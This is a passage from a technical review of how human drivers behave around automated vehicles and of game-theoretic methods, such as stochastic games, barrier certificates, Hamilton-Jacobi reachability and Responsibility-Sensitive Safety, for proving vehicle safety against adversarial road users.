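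There are other reasons to be cautious about the measurements. The median smallest distance during the lane change is 12.1 metres, which is larger than the gap at entry and should be impossible under the paper's definitions. The median lane change lasts 0.6 seconds, barely above the software's half-second minimum, so a slightly different cutoff might change the sample considerably. Tracks recorded by automated cars are generally noisy, and Li, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset*, had to clean theirs before studying how drivers follow one another.

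Even if the two metres are real, drivers may not be exploiting the car. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some may have learned, correctly, that it brakes smoothly and reliably. They also point out that the Waymo car keeps a long distance from the car ahead, which may create the room for these cut-ins. They recommend an extra buffer of at least two metres, but a larger buffer might invite more cut-ins.

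### The same car with a sticker

A field experiment in the Netherlands avoids the main difficulty with the Waymo data by keeping the car's driving the same. For *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) had one professional driver drive a Toyota Prius in every run. In some runs, the car had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel. Eighteen men drove their own cars on the same quiet road. After a practice run, each met the undisguised Prius three times and the disguised one six times, in random order.

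At the start of each run, the participant waited in a parking lot while the Prius approached at 40 km/h. He held up a hand and lowered it at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front. The time left at that moment is his critical gap. Critical gaps were significantly shorter for the fake automated car (p = 0.001). Since the driving was the same, the participants' beliefs about the car probably explain the difference.

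The researchers also gave participants a short text before their last three meetings with the fake automated car. One version described the car as very safe and good at predicting others, and the other warned that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings. After the favourable text, the average critical gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, a drop of about 14 metres at the car's speed. After the warning, it fell from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds, which could be due to chance. The two groups did not differ significantly when compared directly, but with nine people in one and eight in the other, only a very large difference would have been significant.

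Soni and colleagues found no effect on how closely participants followed the Prius (p = 0.72). Half kept a longer distance from the fake automated car and half a shorter one. Effects appeared only when participants were in front of the Prius or about to be, such as when pulling out or moving back into the lane after overtaking. The researchers suggest that people in those positions rely on the automated car to keep a safe distance, while people behind it have to do so themselves. But the position equipment could be off by four metres, so they might have missed a small effect on following.

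The experiment is good evidence that a label can change people's judgment, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in traffic. Participants gave a hand signal instead of making a manoeuvre, so they could be bold without risk. They were all men, most had a technical background, and the researchers had told them how to recognise the automated car. They could also see a person at the wheel, which several said made them feel safe.

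### Following an automated car

Most other studies look at drivers following an automated car. They usually measure headway, the time between the two cars passing the same point. Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues (2019), in *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers*, used an automated Chevrolet Bolt and traffic data from the US-101 freeway. According to a review by Soni and colleagues, the study's nine drivers kept shorter headways and drove more smoothly behind the automated car.

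Wen and colleagues reported something similar in 2022 from Waymo's recordings. According to Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, people behind the Waymo car kept shorter headways but varied their speed less and had more time before a possible collision. Alhuraish and colleagues cite both studies for the opposite result on speed variation. The finding of less variation fits better with other work. Zhang, Masoud and Masoud (2023), in *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers*, used data from the ride-hailing company Lyft and a public collection of freeway recordings, and found that headways behind automated cars were both shorter and less variable.

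None of these three comparisons shows whether people responded to the automation or to the way the car drove. Lu, Tan and Zhang, in *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior of manual vehicle*, favour the second explanation for Waymo's cars, because the automated car varies its speed less and the driver behind has less to react to. They found steadier following but no change in safety. Rahmani and colleagues also mention work by Jiao and others that attributes the shorter headways partly to biases in what an automated car records and to differences between the drivers who happen to be behind it.

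*Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior following an autonomous vehicle* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether drivers respond to how an automated car drives or to knowing that it is automated. When the ten drivers could recognise the automated car, some followed it more closely than a human-driven one, some kept further back and some followed both in the same way. When the two cars looked alike, there was no significant difference in how people followed them. The paper concludes that trust in the technology affects how people follow and that the car's actual driving does not, though ten drivers are too few to rule out a modest effect of driving style. The mixed reactions matter for modelling because they can cancel out, leaving an average effect close to zero even if almost everyone reacts.

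Two designs can separate a reaction to automation from a reaction to driving style. Soni and colleagues changed the label and kept the driving the same, while Zhao and colleagues' second test changed the driving and hid the label. An experiment with all four combinations of label and driving style, in real traffic and with many more people, would also show whether label and style interact. For example, a label might matter only on a car that drives timidly.

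Comparing different makes of automated car gives weaker evidence. Rahmani and colleagues examined about 2,600 encounters at all-way stop junctions, using recordings from Waymo and from Lyft, whose cars drove more cautiously. They conclude that human drivers took advantage of the Lyft cars more often. As part of their evidence, they report that the peak braking needed to avoid a collision when crossing behind a human driver averaged 0.65 metres per second squared for Lyft cars and 0.39 for Waymo cars. But human drivers in the Lyft recordings averaged 0.61 when crossing behind each other, which is close enough to the Lyft cars' figure for the difference to be due to chance. The Lyft data come from Palo Alto and the Waymo data from six cities, so the difference between the makes may be due as much to location as to the cars.

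The effect may also change as automated cars become more common. In the simulator experiment in *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* (2023), participants followed more closely and drove at steadier speeds as the share of automated cars rose. A measurement from a city with a few hundred robotaxis may therefore be out of date once there are thousands. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026), in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, write that how automated cars influence human drivers is still not well understood.

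### Playing chicken with a car that always stops

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), by the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball, makes the best-known argument that people will exploit automated cars, and it predates most of this evidence. It compares a crosswalk to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians today usually give way even when they have priority, because they have more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car will be neither, and it will obey the law, so pedestrians will know they can safely walk out in front of it if it has room to stop. According to the summary in UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, pedestrians in Millard-Ball's model yield to ordinary cars but not to self-driving ones.

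A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the pedestrian's confidence. Let the time saved by crossing at once be worth 1, waiting 0, and being hit −L. If the car fails to stop with probability q, crossing is the better choice when

(1 − q) − qL > 0, that is, when q < 1/(1 + L).

If being hit is a million times as bad as the time saved is good, the risk is worth taking only if q, the probability that the car does not stop, is below about one in a million. People therefore have to be almost certain that this particular car will stop, which is a stronger belief than thinking that automated cars are careful.

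The argument depends on people being able to tell which cars are automated. Waymo's and Lyft's cars carry conspicuous sensors. Recognition seems to matter, at least when drivers follow another car, because the effect in Zhao and colleagues' experiment disappeared when the cars looked alike. However, Soni and colleagues mention a simulator study in which marking the automated cars made no difference to drivers.

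It also assumes that people believe the car will yield. The shorter critical gaps after the favourable text are consistent with this, but Zhao and colleagues' sceptics kept further back. Soni's participants rated their trust in the car about the same whether or not it appeared to be automated, but they acted more boldly in front of it when it did. Perhaps they trusted both cars not to hit them but thought only a human driver would object to their behaviour.

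The weakest premise is that automated cars always yield. In Rahmani and colleagues' data, the automated car went first in about half of the 970 encounters that involved one. These cars were often just taking their turn at a stop sign, but they clearly did not yield to everyone. Engineers can also change how readily the cars yield. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether regulators should let automated cars vary their behaviour somewhat, so that people can't count on them to yield.

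Finally, the argument requires people to act on their expectation that automated cars will yield. The cut-ins in front of Waymo cars fit this prediction at distances of five to ten metres but not below five, where a driver confident of being let in would have the most to gain. Shorter headways behind an automated car don't bear on the argument, because the car in front does not yield to the one following it. The argument is mainly about pedestrians, and none of these measurements cover them. Soni and colleagues found no consensus in earlier research on whether pedestrians and cyclists behave differently around a car they can recognise as automated.

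The evidence supports a mild version of Millard-Ball's argument, in which some drivers leave less room in front of a car they believe is automated. It does not support his scenario of pedestrians walking into the street at will, although he set that scenario in 2050, with automated cars everywhere.

### From shorter gaps to crashes

These studies measured gaps, headways and times to collision, not crashes, and one of these measures can fall while another rises. Wen and colleagues' drivers, for example, had shorter headways but longer times to collision. In Rahmani and colleagues' data, drivers who crossed behind an automated car came closer to a collision on average than those who crossed behind a human driver.

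The Waymo cut-ins show how much the answer can depend on an unmeasured number. Let a be the probability that a cut-in at under 5 metres ends in a crash and b the probability for one at 5 to 10 metres, and ignore larger gaps. The average risk per cut-in is then

- 0.091a + 0.589b in front of the Waymo car;
- 0.144a + 0.374b in front of a human driver.

The Waymo car has the higher risk only if a is less than about four times b. If the shortest gaps are more dangerous than that, a cut-in in front of the Waymo car is safer on average, even though its median gap is two metres shorter. This also assumes that both cars respond equally well, but an automated car may well brake sooner. The risk per kilometre also depends on how often people cut in. The counts of 706 and 3,172 do not measure this, because each scene has one Waymo car and any number of others.

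## Treating the other agent as an opponent: games and the order of moves

Engineers can't predict from measured gaps and headways how one driver will respond to a new controller. A safety proof doesn't need that prediction if it assumes that the other agent will do whatever is worst for the car, within stated limits. Game theory supplies the mathematics. Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues argued in *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games* (2011) that random noise is an inadequate model when rational agents with competing aims can affect the system.

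### A game with some noise left in it

The fuller version of the theory, by Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2013), in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, splits the disturbance w into two parts. An opponent chooses d from a permitted set D. Everything else, such as wind, stays in a random term η (eta) with a known distribution. If s is the full state, including the other agent's position and speed, and a is the controller's action, the next state is

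s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), d(t), η(t)).

The controller tries to reach a target set without entering an unsafe set, and the opponent tries to prevent it. The game is zero-sum, meaning that any increase in one side's chance of success lowers the other's by the same amount. At each step, both sides see the state. The controller chooses a, the opponent sees a and chooses d, and then the noise is drawn. Game theorists use the term "information pattern" for what each side knows when it chooses.

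Let J_n(s) be the controller's chance of success with n steps left. The calculation runs backwards from the deadline, as for an ordinary reach-avoid probability, but the step outside the target and unsafe sets becomes

J_n(s) = max_a min_d E_η[ J_{n−1}( f(s, a, d, η) ) ].

The average is now over η alone. The recursion finds the most harmful response to each action, then picks the action whose worst response is least harmful.

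Ding and colleagues prove that this recursion gives the max-min value, which is the best probability of success that any controller can guarantee against the worst permitted response. One controller achieves at least this probability against every opponent strategy in the model, and one opponent strategy limits every controller to at most this probability. The best controller chooses its actions deterministically from only the time and the current state.

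The theorem requires both sides' action sets to be compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the probabilities of the next state to vary continuously with a and d. Finite action sets always qualify. The probabilities may still jump as the state changes, for example when a flight computer switches modes.

### Who moves first

Ding and colleagues include an example small enough to work by hand. A single number v changes in one step to

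v′ = 2v + a + d + η,

where a, d and η all lie between −1 and 1 and η is uniform. The controller succeeds if v′ ends up within 1/4 of zero. Suppose v starts at 0.4, so that it would double to 0.8 if nobody did anything.

Without noise, v′ would land at c = 0.8 + a + d. The noise spreads v′ evenly over an interval of length 2 centred on c, and the target has length 0.5. If |c| is at most 0.75, the whole target lies inside the interval and the chance of success is 0.5/2, or 25%. For larger |c|, part of the target falls outside the interval and the chance drops to (1.25 − |c|)/2, reaching zero at |c| = 1.25.

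| How d arises | Controller's best action | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform noise | a = −0.8 | 23.4% |
| Opponent sees a, then chooses d | a = −0.8 | 12.5% |
| Opponent chooses d, then the controller sees it | Depends on d | 22.5% |
| Both choose at the same moment | a = −0.8 | 12.5% |

With a = −0.8, c equals d. If d is uniform noise, it lies within 0.75 of zero three quarters of the time, and the chance of success is then 25%. In the remaining quarter, the chance averages 18.75%. The overall chance is therefore 15/64, or about 23.4%.

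An opponent who sees a = −0.8 picks d = 1 or d = −1, so |c| = 1 and the chance is 12.5%. Any other action would leave c off centre and let the opponent push it further out. The range of d is the same as before, but the noise model nearly doubles the estimate.

If the controller sees d before choosing a, it can usually cancel d. The opponent's best choice is d = 1, because the controller would then need a = −1.8 but can only go down to −1. That leaves c at 0.8 and the chance at 22.5%.

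When both sides choose at once, neither sees the other's move, so the result must lie between 12.5% and 22.5%. Here the opponent has to randomise, because if it always chose d = 1, a controller that expected this would get 22.5%. If the opponent flips a fair coin between 1 and −1, no action gives the controller more than 12.5%, since whatever helps against one value hurts at least as much against the other. So the controller loses nothing by revealing its action in this example.

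In other games, the controller loses a lot by moving first. Suppose two vehicles meet head-on in a lane, each can swerve to the left or right side of the lane, and the opponent wants a crash. An opponent who sees the controller's choice can always swerve to the same side, so the guaranteed chance of safety is zero. If they choose at the same moment, a controller that picks a side at random is safe half the time.

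Ding and colleagues still let the opponent see the controller's action before choosing its own, because they want a guarantee that holds whatever the other agent knows. This information pattern also ensures that a deterministic controller is good enough. A driver who reacts to brake lights half a second late has less information than the opponent in the model, so the guarantee covers that driver. The researchers acknowledge that the choice makes the result more conservative and suggest studying other information patterns, which would require ways to compute randomised controllers.

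### Two aircraft and an unknown intention

Their main application is a pair of aircraft at the same altitude. The controller flies the first and the opponent flies the second, because air traffic control may not know what the second pilot intends to do. Both fly at a constant 6 nautical miles per minute, and every 15 seconds each chooses to fly straight or turn left or right at one degree per second. The state consists of the second aircraft's position (two coordinates) and heading (one coordinate) relative to the first. The controller fails if the distance between them falls below 5 nautical miles at any time in the next 2.5 minutes (ten steps).

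Wind remains random, and it affects the relative position less when the aircraft are close together, because they are then flying through much the same air. Keeping η in the model avoids having to assume, as a purely worst-case analysis would, that the wind also pushes the aircraft together.

The researchers computed the risk on a grid of 121 × 81 × 73 points, about 715,000, with a spacing of a quarter of a nautical mile and five degrees. They then mapped the starting positions from which the worst-case risk is at least 1%. Outside that region, the first aircraft has at least a 99% chance of keeping its distance for 2.5 minutes, whatever turns the second one makes. The same calculation produces a table of which way the first aircraft should turn. It can stay on course while the two are far apart, and needs to take evasive action only as the second approaches the edge of the 1% region.

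The 99% figure has two limitations. The calculation stops after 2.5 minutes, so it doesn't account for whether the aircraft are about to come too close at that point. The figure is also computed on a grid, and Ding and colleagues leave for future work a proof that grid results for the game converge to the true values. Kamgarpour and colleagues cite such a proof for systems without an opponent, where the error shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing.

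The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, and Ding and colleagues put the practical limit at about four. A third aircraft would add three coordinates, and at the same spacing the grid would need about 510 billion points. Ding and colleagues suggest computing the risk for each pair of aircraft and letting air traffic controllers deal with the riskiest pairs first. But a turn that avoids one aircraft may lead towards another, so three safe pairs do not guarantee that all three aircraft are safe together.

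Some problems split into smaller ones. Kamgarpour and colleagues consider a small helicopter that must hover within 0.2 metres, along each axis, of a point above a moving ground vehicle, which can accelerate in any way within its limits. They replace one four-dimensional calculation with two two-dimensional ones, because the helicopter's roll moves it along one axis and its pitch along the other. The two-aircraft problem does not split this way, because every turn by the first aircraft changes all three coordinates.

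### One certificate for every strategy

A supermartingale certificate V avoids the grid of values, and it can cover an opponent with one change. The condition on its expected next value must now hold for every permitted d:

E_η[ V( f(s, π(s), d, η) ) ] ≤ V(s) for every state s that is not unsafe and every d in D.

To see why this is enough, take any strategy for the other agent. Its choice d(t) may depend on the whole history h(t), the car's current action, its policy and private coin flips. It cannot depend on η(t), which has not yet arrived. Since η(t) is independent of everything the agent used to make its choice,

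E[ V(s(t+1)) | h(t), d(t) ] = E_η[ V( f(s(t), π(s(t)), d(t), η) ) ] ≤ V(s(t)).

Averaging over the possible values of d(t) preserves the inequality. This restores the step of the original proof that fails when the other agent reacts, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The probability of ever becoming unsafe is therefore at most V(s(0)).

*Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) proves a counterpart to this result for games with countably many states. If a function is zero in the state to avoid, never exceeds 1 and never falls on average after any history, its starting value is a lower bound on the probability of avoiding that state forever.

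The pedestrian crossing shows what the robust condition achieves. Suppose the woman may step out with any probability from 0 to 1/3 at each step, for any reason, and otherwise the margin grows by a metre. The encounter ends at three metres. Let V be 1 at zero metres, 3/7 at one, 1/7 at two and 0 at three. If she steps out with probability 1/3, the expected next value at one metre is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/7 = 3/7,

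and at two metres it is 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/7. If she steps out less often, both are lower. So a car that starts with one metre of margin has a collision risk of at most 3/7, or 42.9%.

This certificate covers both a woman who reacts to a short margin and one who reacts to braking, two cases the engineers could not tell apart with any amount of data from the old controller. It also covers the regular who has learned the car's habits, as long as her probability of stepping out never exceeds 1/3. The engineers need evidence for that limit but not for the rule she follows. The resulting bound is looser, since the true risk is only 33.3% if she reacts to the margin alone.

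Without the restriction on future noise, an opponent in the one-step example could see η before choosing d, then pick d = 1 whenever η was positive and d = −1 whenever it was negative. With a = −0.8, v′ would always be at least 1 away from zero, and the chance of success would fall from 12.5% to zero. A driver who can see a patch of ice that the car's sensors miss has this kind of advantage. Engineers can account for it by modeling the ice as part of d instead of η, so that the proof covers the worst case for the ice as well.

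When engineers design a controller and a certificate together, the order of moves affects what the certificate must require of the controller's actions. *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (2019) handles a system without an opponent and requires that, in every state, some action keeps the certificate's expected next value from rising by more than a constant. With an opponent, a single action in each state must meet this requirement for every opponent move d. If the action could depend on d, the controller would have to know d in advance.

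In *Linear Temporal Logic Satisfaction in Adversarial Environments using Secure Control Barrier Certificates*, Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2019) build certificates for the order of moves that Ding and colleagues use. They can search for a polynomial certificate with sum-of-squares, a standard optimisation method, if the system's dynamics are polynomial. They consider only opponents whose choice depends on the time, the state and the controller's current action. But by the argument above, a certificate that meets the robust condition for every d also covers opponents with memory.

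Some unknowns stay fixed throughout an encounter, such as how bold a particular driver is. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, add such parameters to the state so that ordinary certificates apply. Their "demonic" guarantee requires the bound to hold for every strategy and every value of the parameters, which is the right requirement if the other agent chooses the strategy. Their "angelic" guarantee requires only that, for each value, the bound holds for some strategy. Because that strategy may depend on the value, an angelic guarantee is useful to a car only if it can learn the driver's boldness in time.

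### Continuous time

Real vehicles move simultaneously. In continuous time, the state changes at the rate f(s, a, d), and the usual approach, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, has no random term. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), which uses short discrete steps, includes wind gusts, adversarial agents and unmodelled friction in the same worst-case d. The result classifies each state as safe or unsafe instead of giving a probability.

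Let g(s) be positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. For two aircraft, g could be the distance between them minus the minimum allowed. Let W(τ, s) be the lowest value g reaches in the next τ seconds, starting from s, if the controller tries to keep that value high and the opponent tries to bring it down. If W is positive, the controller can stay safe for τ seconds against anything the opponent does. The states where W is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube, from which the opponent can force a failure within τ seconds.

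W solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality, which Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, write in this form:

max{ ∂W/∂τ − H(s, ∇W), W − g } = 0, with W(0, s) = g(s) and H(s, p) = max_a min_d p · f(s, a, d).

The gradient ∇W points in the direction W increases fastest, and ∇W · f is the rate at which W changes as the state moves. H is the best rate the controller can secure when the opponent responds as harmfully as possible. The term W − g keeps W from exceeding g, because the worst moment in the next τ seconds cannot be better than the present one.

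If the controller had to commit to its steering for the whole period and the opponent could read the plan, the opponent would know the controller's future steering. The standard theory therefore limits the opponent to non-anticipative strategies. If two steering signals are identical up to time t, the opponent's responses to them must also be identical up to time t. The opponent can react instantly to the controller's current steering but not to its future steering.

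For many vehicles, this instant reaction gives no advantage. If a and d contribute separately to the velocity, as the two pilots' turns do in the equations for the aircraft, H is the sum of a part that only the controller affects and a part that only the opponent affects. Each side's best choice is then the same whoever moves first. In the one-step example a and d also add up, but the order mattered because the chance of success is not proportional to their sum. So part of the pessimism in a discrete-time game comes from long steps, since with 15-second steps the pilot who moves second knows how the other will turn for the next 15 seconds.

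### Neural networks that stand in for the grid

Hamilton-Jacobi methods on a grid come to need as much computation as the stochastic game, so researchers now train neural networks to approximate W. The network takes a state and a time as inputs, and training penalises it wherever it violates the equation. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that such approximations are generally not guaranteed to be correct.

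Givens and colleagues show how this matters in a game between two aircraft, one trying to collide with the other. The usual training method, DeepReach, penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network can easily make W too high and label an unsafe state safe. Their method pushes errors towards caution by aiming for a solution slightly below the true W, with the margin controlled by ε. They prove that the exact solution to this shifted problem never labels an unsafe state safe. The trained network only approximates that solution, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

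They tested both methods on two descriptions of the same game, one with three coordinates (relative position and heading) and one with six (the position and heading of each aircraft). With six coordinates, DeepReach classified 1.2% of unsafe states as safe, while the new method did so for 0.06%. They then simulated encounters from starting points that were safe according to the exact solution, against an opponent that used a trained network to choose its moves. The networks intervened only when they classified the situation as dangerous.

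| Share of encounters ending in a collision | Three coordinates | Six coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| No safety system | 21.5% | 16.0% |
| DeepReach | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| Givens and colleagues' method | 0.4% | 7.8% |

An accurate W would have prevented almost all of these collisions. The two columns describe the same physical game, so the much worse results with six coordinates come from the approximation rather than from a stronger opponent. The paper also tests systems with nine and thirteen coordinates, but neither has an adversary.

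Givens and colleagues estimate how far a network can be wrong by checking the equation at 200,000 random states. This gives a bound on the error that holds for 99% of states, with 99.9% confidence. They say that this is not a formal certificate. The remaining 1% of states are a more serious problem against an opponent, because it does not choose states at random and may be able to steer towards them.

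### Checking a controller that already exists

Solving for W finds the best possible controller, so a positive W shows only that some controller can stay safe. A manufacturer usually wants to know whether the neural network it has already trained will stay safe. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) fixes the controller, which removes the maximum over a from H. The remaining inputs are d and the error e in the controller's estimate of the state, and both take their worst values.

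Finding the worst case exactly is hard because the network responds to e in a complicated way. Lin and colleagues use existing tools to compute a box that contains every action the network could take for the permitted errors, then assume the worst action in the box. The result is safe to rely on, but the box may include actions that the network would never take, and a larger box causes more safe states to fail the test. They apply the method to an aircraft that taxies along a centreline using a camera, and to a rover.

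In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) verify a neural controller by following every possible response to it. Their system, a version of VerticalCAS, advises a pilot once a second to climb, descend or do neither, to avoid another aircraft that flies a fixed course. The pilot is the agent that reacts to the controller, and may follow an instruction more or less sharply. The researchers allow three accelerations for each instruction, so there are three branches after one second and 729 after six.

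The program translates each branch into equations and inequalities and searches for a starting point that leads to danger. In one encounter, the pilot starts about 130 feet above the other aircraft and is descending at 22.5 feet per second. The network outputs a climb advisory, but if the pilot responds as gently as the model allows, the aircraft are within 98 feet vertically after three seconds, just inside the 100-foot danger band. They are still 22 seconds apart horizontally, so this is a warning and not a collision. At an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, the program proves that no branch enters the band at any of the six steps.

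That proof took about 13 minutes on eight parallel processes for the sixth second alone. Following the same encounter for the full 25 seconds until the aircraft meet would produce about 850 billion branches. The proof also covers only the three accelerations, not the values between them. Akintunde and colleagues show that the general problem is undecidable without a time limit, meaning no program can solve every case.

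### Monitors in service

All these proofs apply only while the other agent stays within the permitted set. A monitor that checks a certificate while the car is driving might detect when the agent leaves the set. The betting monitor of Giacobbe and colleagues could in principle do this, since it responds to any excessive rise in V. Their theory assumes a Markov process, but the proof that false alarms are rare requires only that V is not expected to rise, given everything observed so far. If a certificate meets the robust condition, the limit on false alarms therefore holds against any permitted opponent, including one with memory.

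Detection is less certain. The researchers tested the monitor on faults in physical systems that don't react to the controller, such as a building that loses heat and a controller whose commands arrive too weak. In a system of water tanks, when the certificate's condition failed in 5.5% of observations, no version of the monitor raised an alarm in any of 50 runs. When the condition failed in 11%, the best version raised an alarm in 34 of 50 runs, typically after about 28,500 observations. That version bets more heavily in states close to those where V has risen before. This should work well against a driver who cuts in only when the car is exposed, but nobody has tested it against such a driver.

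The problem of delay arises at the crossing with the original certificate, V(m) = (1/4)^m, and the woman who steps out a third of the time when the car brakes at one metre. At that distance, V can rise only if the car hits her, so only collisions provide evidence against the certificate. Even a monitor that knew her true probability, bet the ideal amount and carried its winnings from one encounter to the next would need about 60 encounters, about 20 of them ending in a collision, to reach the alarm level of 20 units.

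A finer measure of margin would give earlier warnings, since V could rise during near misses. But the monitor would still need repeated evidence, and a single hostile encounter may end before it has enough. Monitoring is better suited to detecting when a fleet's certificate no longer matches local drivers.

### When the other agent is not an enemy

A proof that treats the other driver as an opponent holds for all behaviour inside the permitted set, including courtesy, distraction and random mistakes. It does not depend on motives, so it remains valid even though most drivers have no wish to hit anyone. If they behave less dangerously than the worst case, the true risk is below the bound.

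A stronger objection is that the bound may be too loose to use. Suppose v starts at 0.7 instead of 0.4 in the one-step example. If d is uniform noise, the best chance of success is 20%. If an opponent chooses d, the chance is zero, because the controller can bring c down only to 0.4 before the opponent pushes it to 1.4. The guarantee is still true, but an engineer can't use it to choose between actions.

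Cars on country roads routinely pass oncoming traffic with perhaps 1.5 metres to spare. An opponent that accelerated sideways at 4 metres per second squared would cross that gap in less than 0.9 seconds, and a car with a ditch on its other side could not get out of the way. If the permitted set allows such a swerve, no controller can guarantee safety, so the only cautious choice is to stay off the road.

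The same analysis restricts aircraft much less, because they normally keep miles apart. An ordinary controller can fly the aircraft most of the time, and the worst-case controller takes over only near the edge of the unsafe region. In Givens and colleagues' simulated encounters between two aircraft, the safety system intervened in about 4% to 9% of time steps.

For cars, a useful guarantee has to rule out behaviour like the sudden swerve, using either limits based on traffic rules and measured driving or a model of what drivers want. Narrower limits give tighter bounds but are more likely to be exceeded. Givens and colleagues tested this by making the pursuing aircraft faster, and the other one slower, than they had assumed when training their networks. For a network trained with a margin of ε = 0.05, the collision rate stayed roughly constant until both speeds were off by about 5%, then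 rose. Networks trained with larger margins tolerated larger errors but labelled more safe states as unsafe.

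## Limiting what other road users are assumed to do

Like an oncoming swerve, a swerve by a surrounding car can be impossible to escape. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe a car on a busy highway with others in front, behind and on both sides, any of which could steer into it. This situation arises on every highway with more than two lanes, so a car could obey a rule against getting into it only by "staying in the parking lot".

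Human drivers rely on others to behave reasonably and are legally required to take reasonable care themselves. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed expressing such assumptions as numbers so that engineers could use them in proofs.

### The permitted behaviour set

The permitted behaviour set D(s) contains the moves that the max-min game allows the other driver in state s. For a car ahead, it might include braking at any rate up to 8 metres per second squared and exclude reversing. The proof does not cover moves outside D(s).

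The full risk therefore has two parts. Let V be a certificate that meets the robust condition for every move in D(s), and let ε(π) be the probability that somebody leaves the set during a journey with controller π. Then

P(collision) ≤ V(s(0)) + ε(π).

A collision happens either while everyone is inside the set, a case V covers, or after someone has left it. If V is one in ten million and ε, the chance that someone leaves the set during a journey, is one in ten thousand, the bound on collision risk is about one in ten thousand. The true risk may be much lower, because most bad driving does not end in a crash. Adding moves to the set lowers ε but usually raises V or makes the car too cautious to be useful.

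A permitted set replaces a full model of other people's reactions with one number, ε. V(s(0)) holds however the others react, but ε still depends on the controller π. If people cut in more sharply in front of a car they know to be automated, ε rises even though the proof has not changed.

### The robot that stops moving

Assuming too large a set of possible movements can leave a robot unable to move, most obviously in a crowd. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second can reach any point within an area of about 7 square metres in one second. With one person per square metre, a typical spot on the floor is within reach of about seven people, so the robot cannot move if it must avoid every place where somebody might be.

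Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive moves. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, call this the freezing robot problem. They argue that predicting each person's path more precisely doesn't address its cause.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the example of people walking shoulder to shoulder towards a robot. Even a planner that knew exactly where each person would go if the robot were absent would find no gap and would send the robot around them, although they would actually move apart to let it through. Trautman's planner therefore predicts the paths of the robot and the people jointly, assuming that everyone helps to avoid collisions.

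A study tested a robot planner that models cooperation between people and the robot, using 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Excess caution can be dangerous as well as slow, since in one run the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

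These results support including some cooperation in the model, but they don't guarantee safety. A robot designed to rely on people stepping aside may drive at someone who is looking at a phone. The results also come from a small indoor robot, and a pedestrian has much less time to make room for a car.

A safety proof can rely on other drivers to cooperate if it specifies how much cooperation it assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose rules that let a car without priority join a main road if the approaching driver has room to stop in time. They reject the stricter rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because in most countries a car following that rule would block traffic.

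### A following distance with every assumption stated

The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't seize the right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

Let the rear car travel at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The front car may brake at up to b_f. The rear car has a response time ρ (rho), during which it might still be accelerating at up to a. After that it brakes at b_r or harder. The worst case has three pieces:

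1. The front car brakes as hard as permitted and stops after v_f² / (2b_f).
2. The rear car covers v_r ρ + aρ²/2 during its response time and reaches speed v_r + aρ.
3. The rear car then brakes as gently as permitted and needs another (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) to stop.

The smallest safe gap is the rear car's total distance minus the front car's, or zero if that is negative:

d_min = max{ 0, v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f) }.

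Comparing the stopping points is enough when b_r is smaller than b_f. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car slows faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and will brake at 4 or more, and the front car brakes at 8 or less. Then

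d_min = 10 + 0.375 + 21.5²/8 − 400/16 = 10 + 0.375 + 57.78 − 25 ≈ 43.2 metres.

| Change to one assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 68.2 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 62.6 m |
| Rear car always brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 23.9 m |

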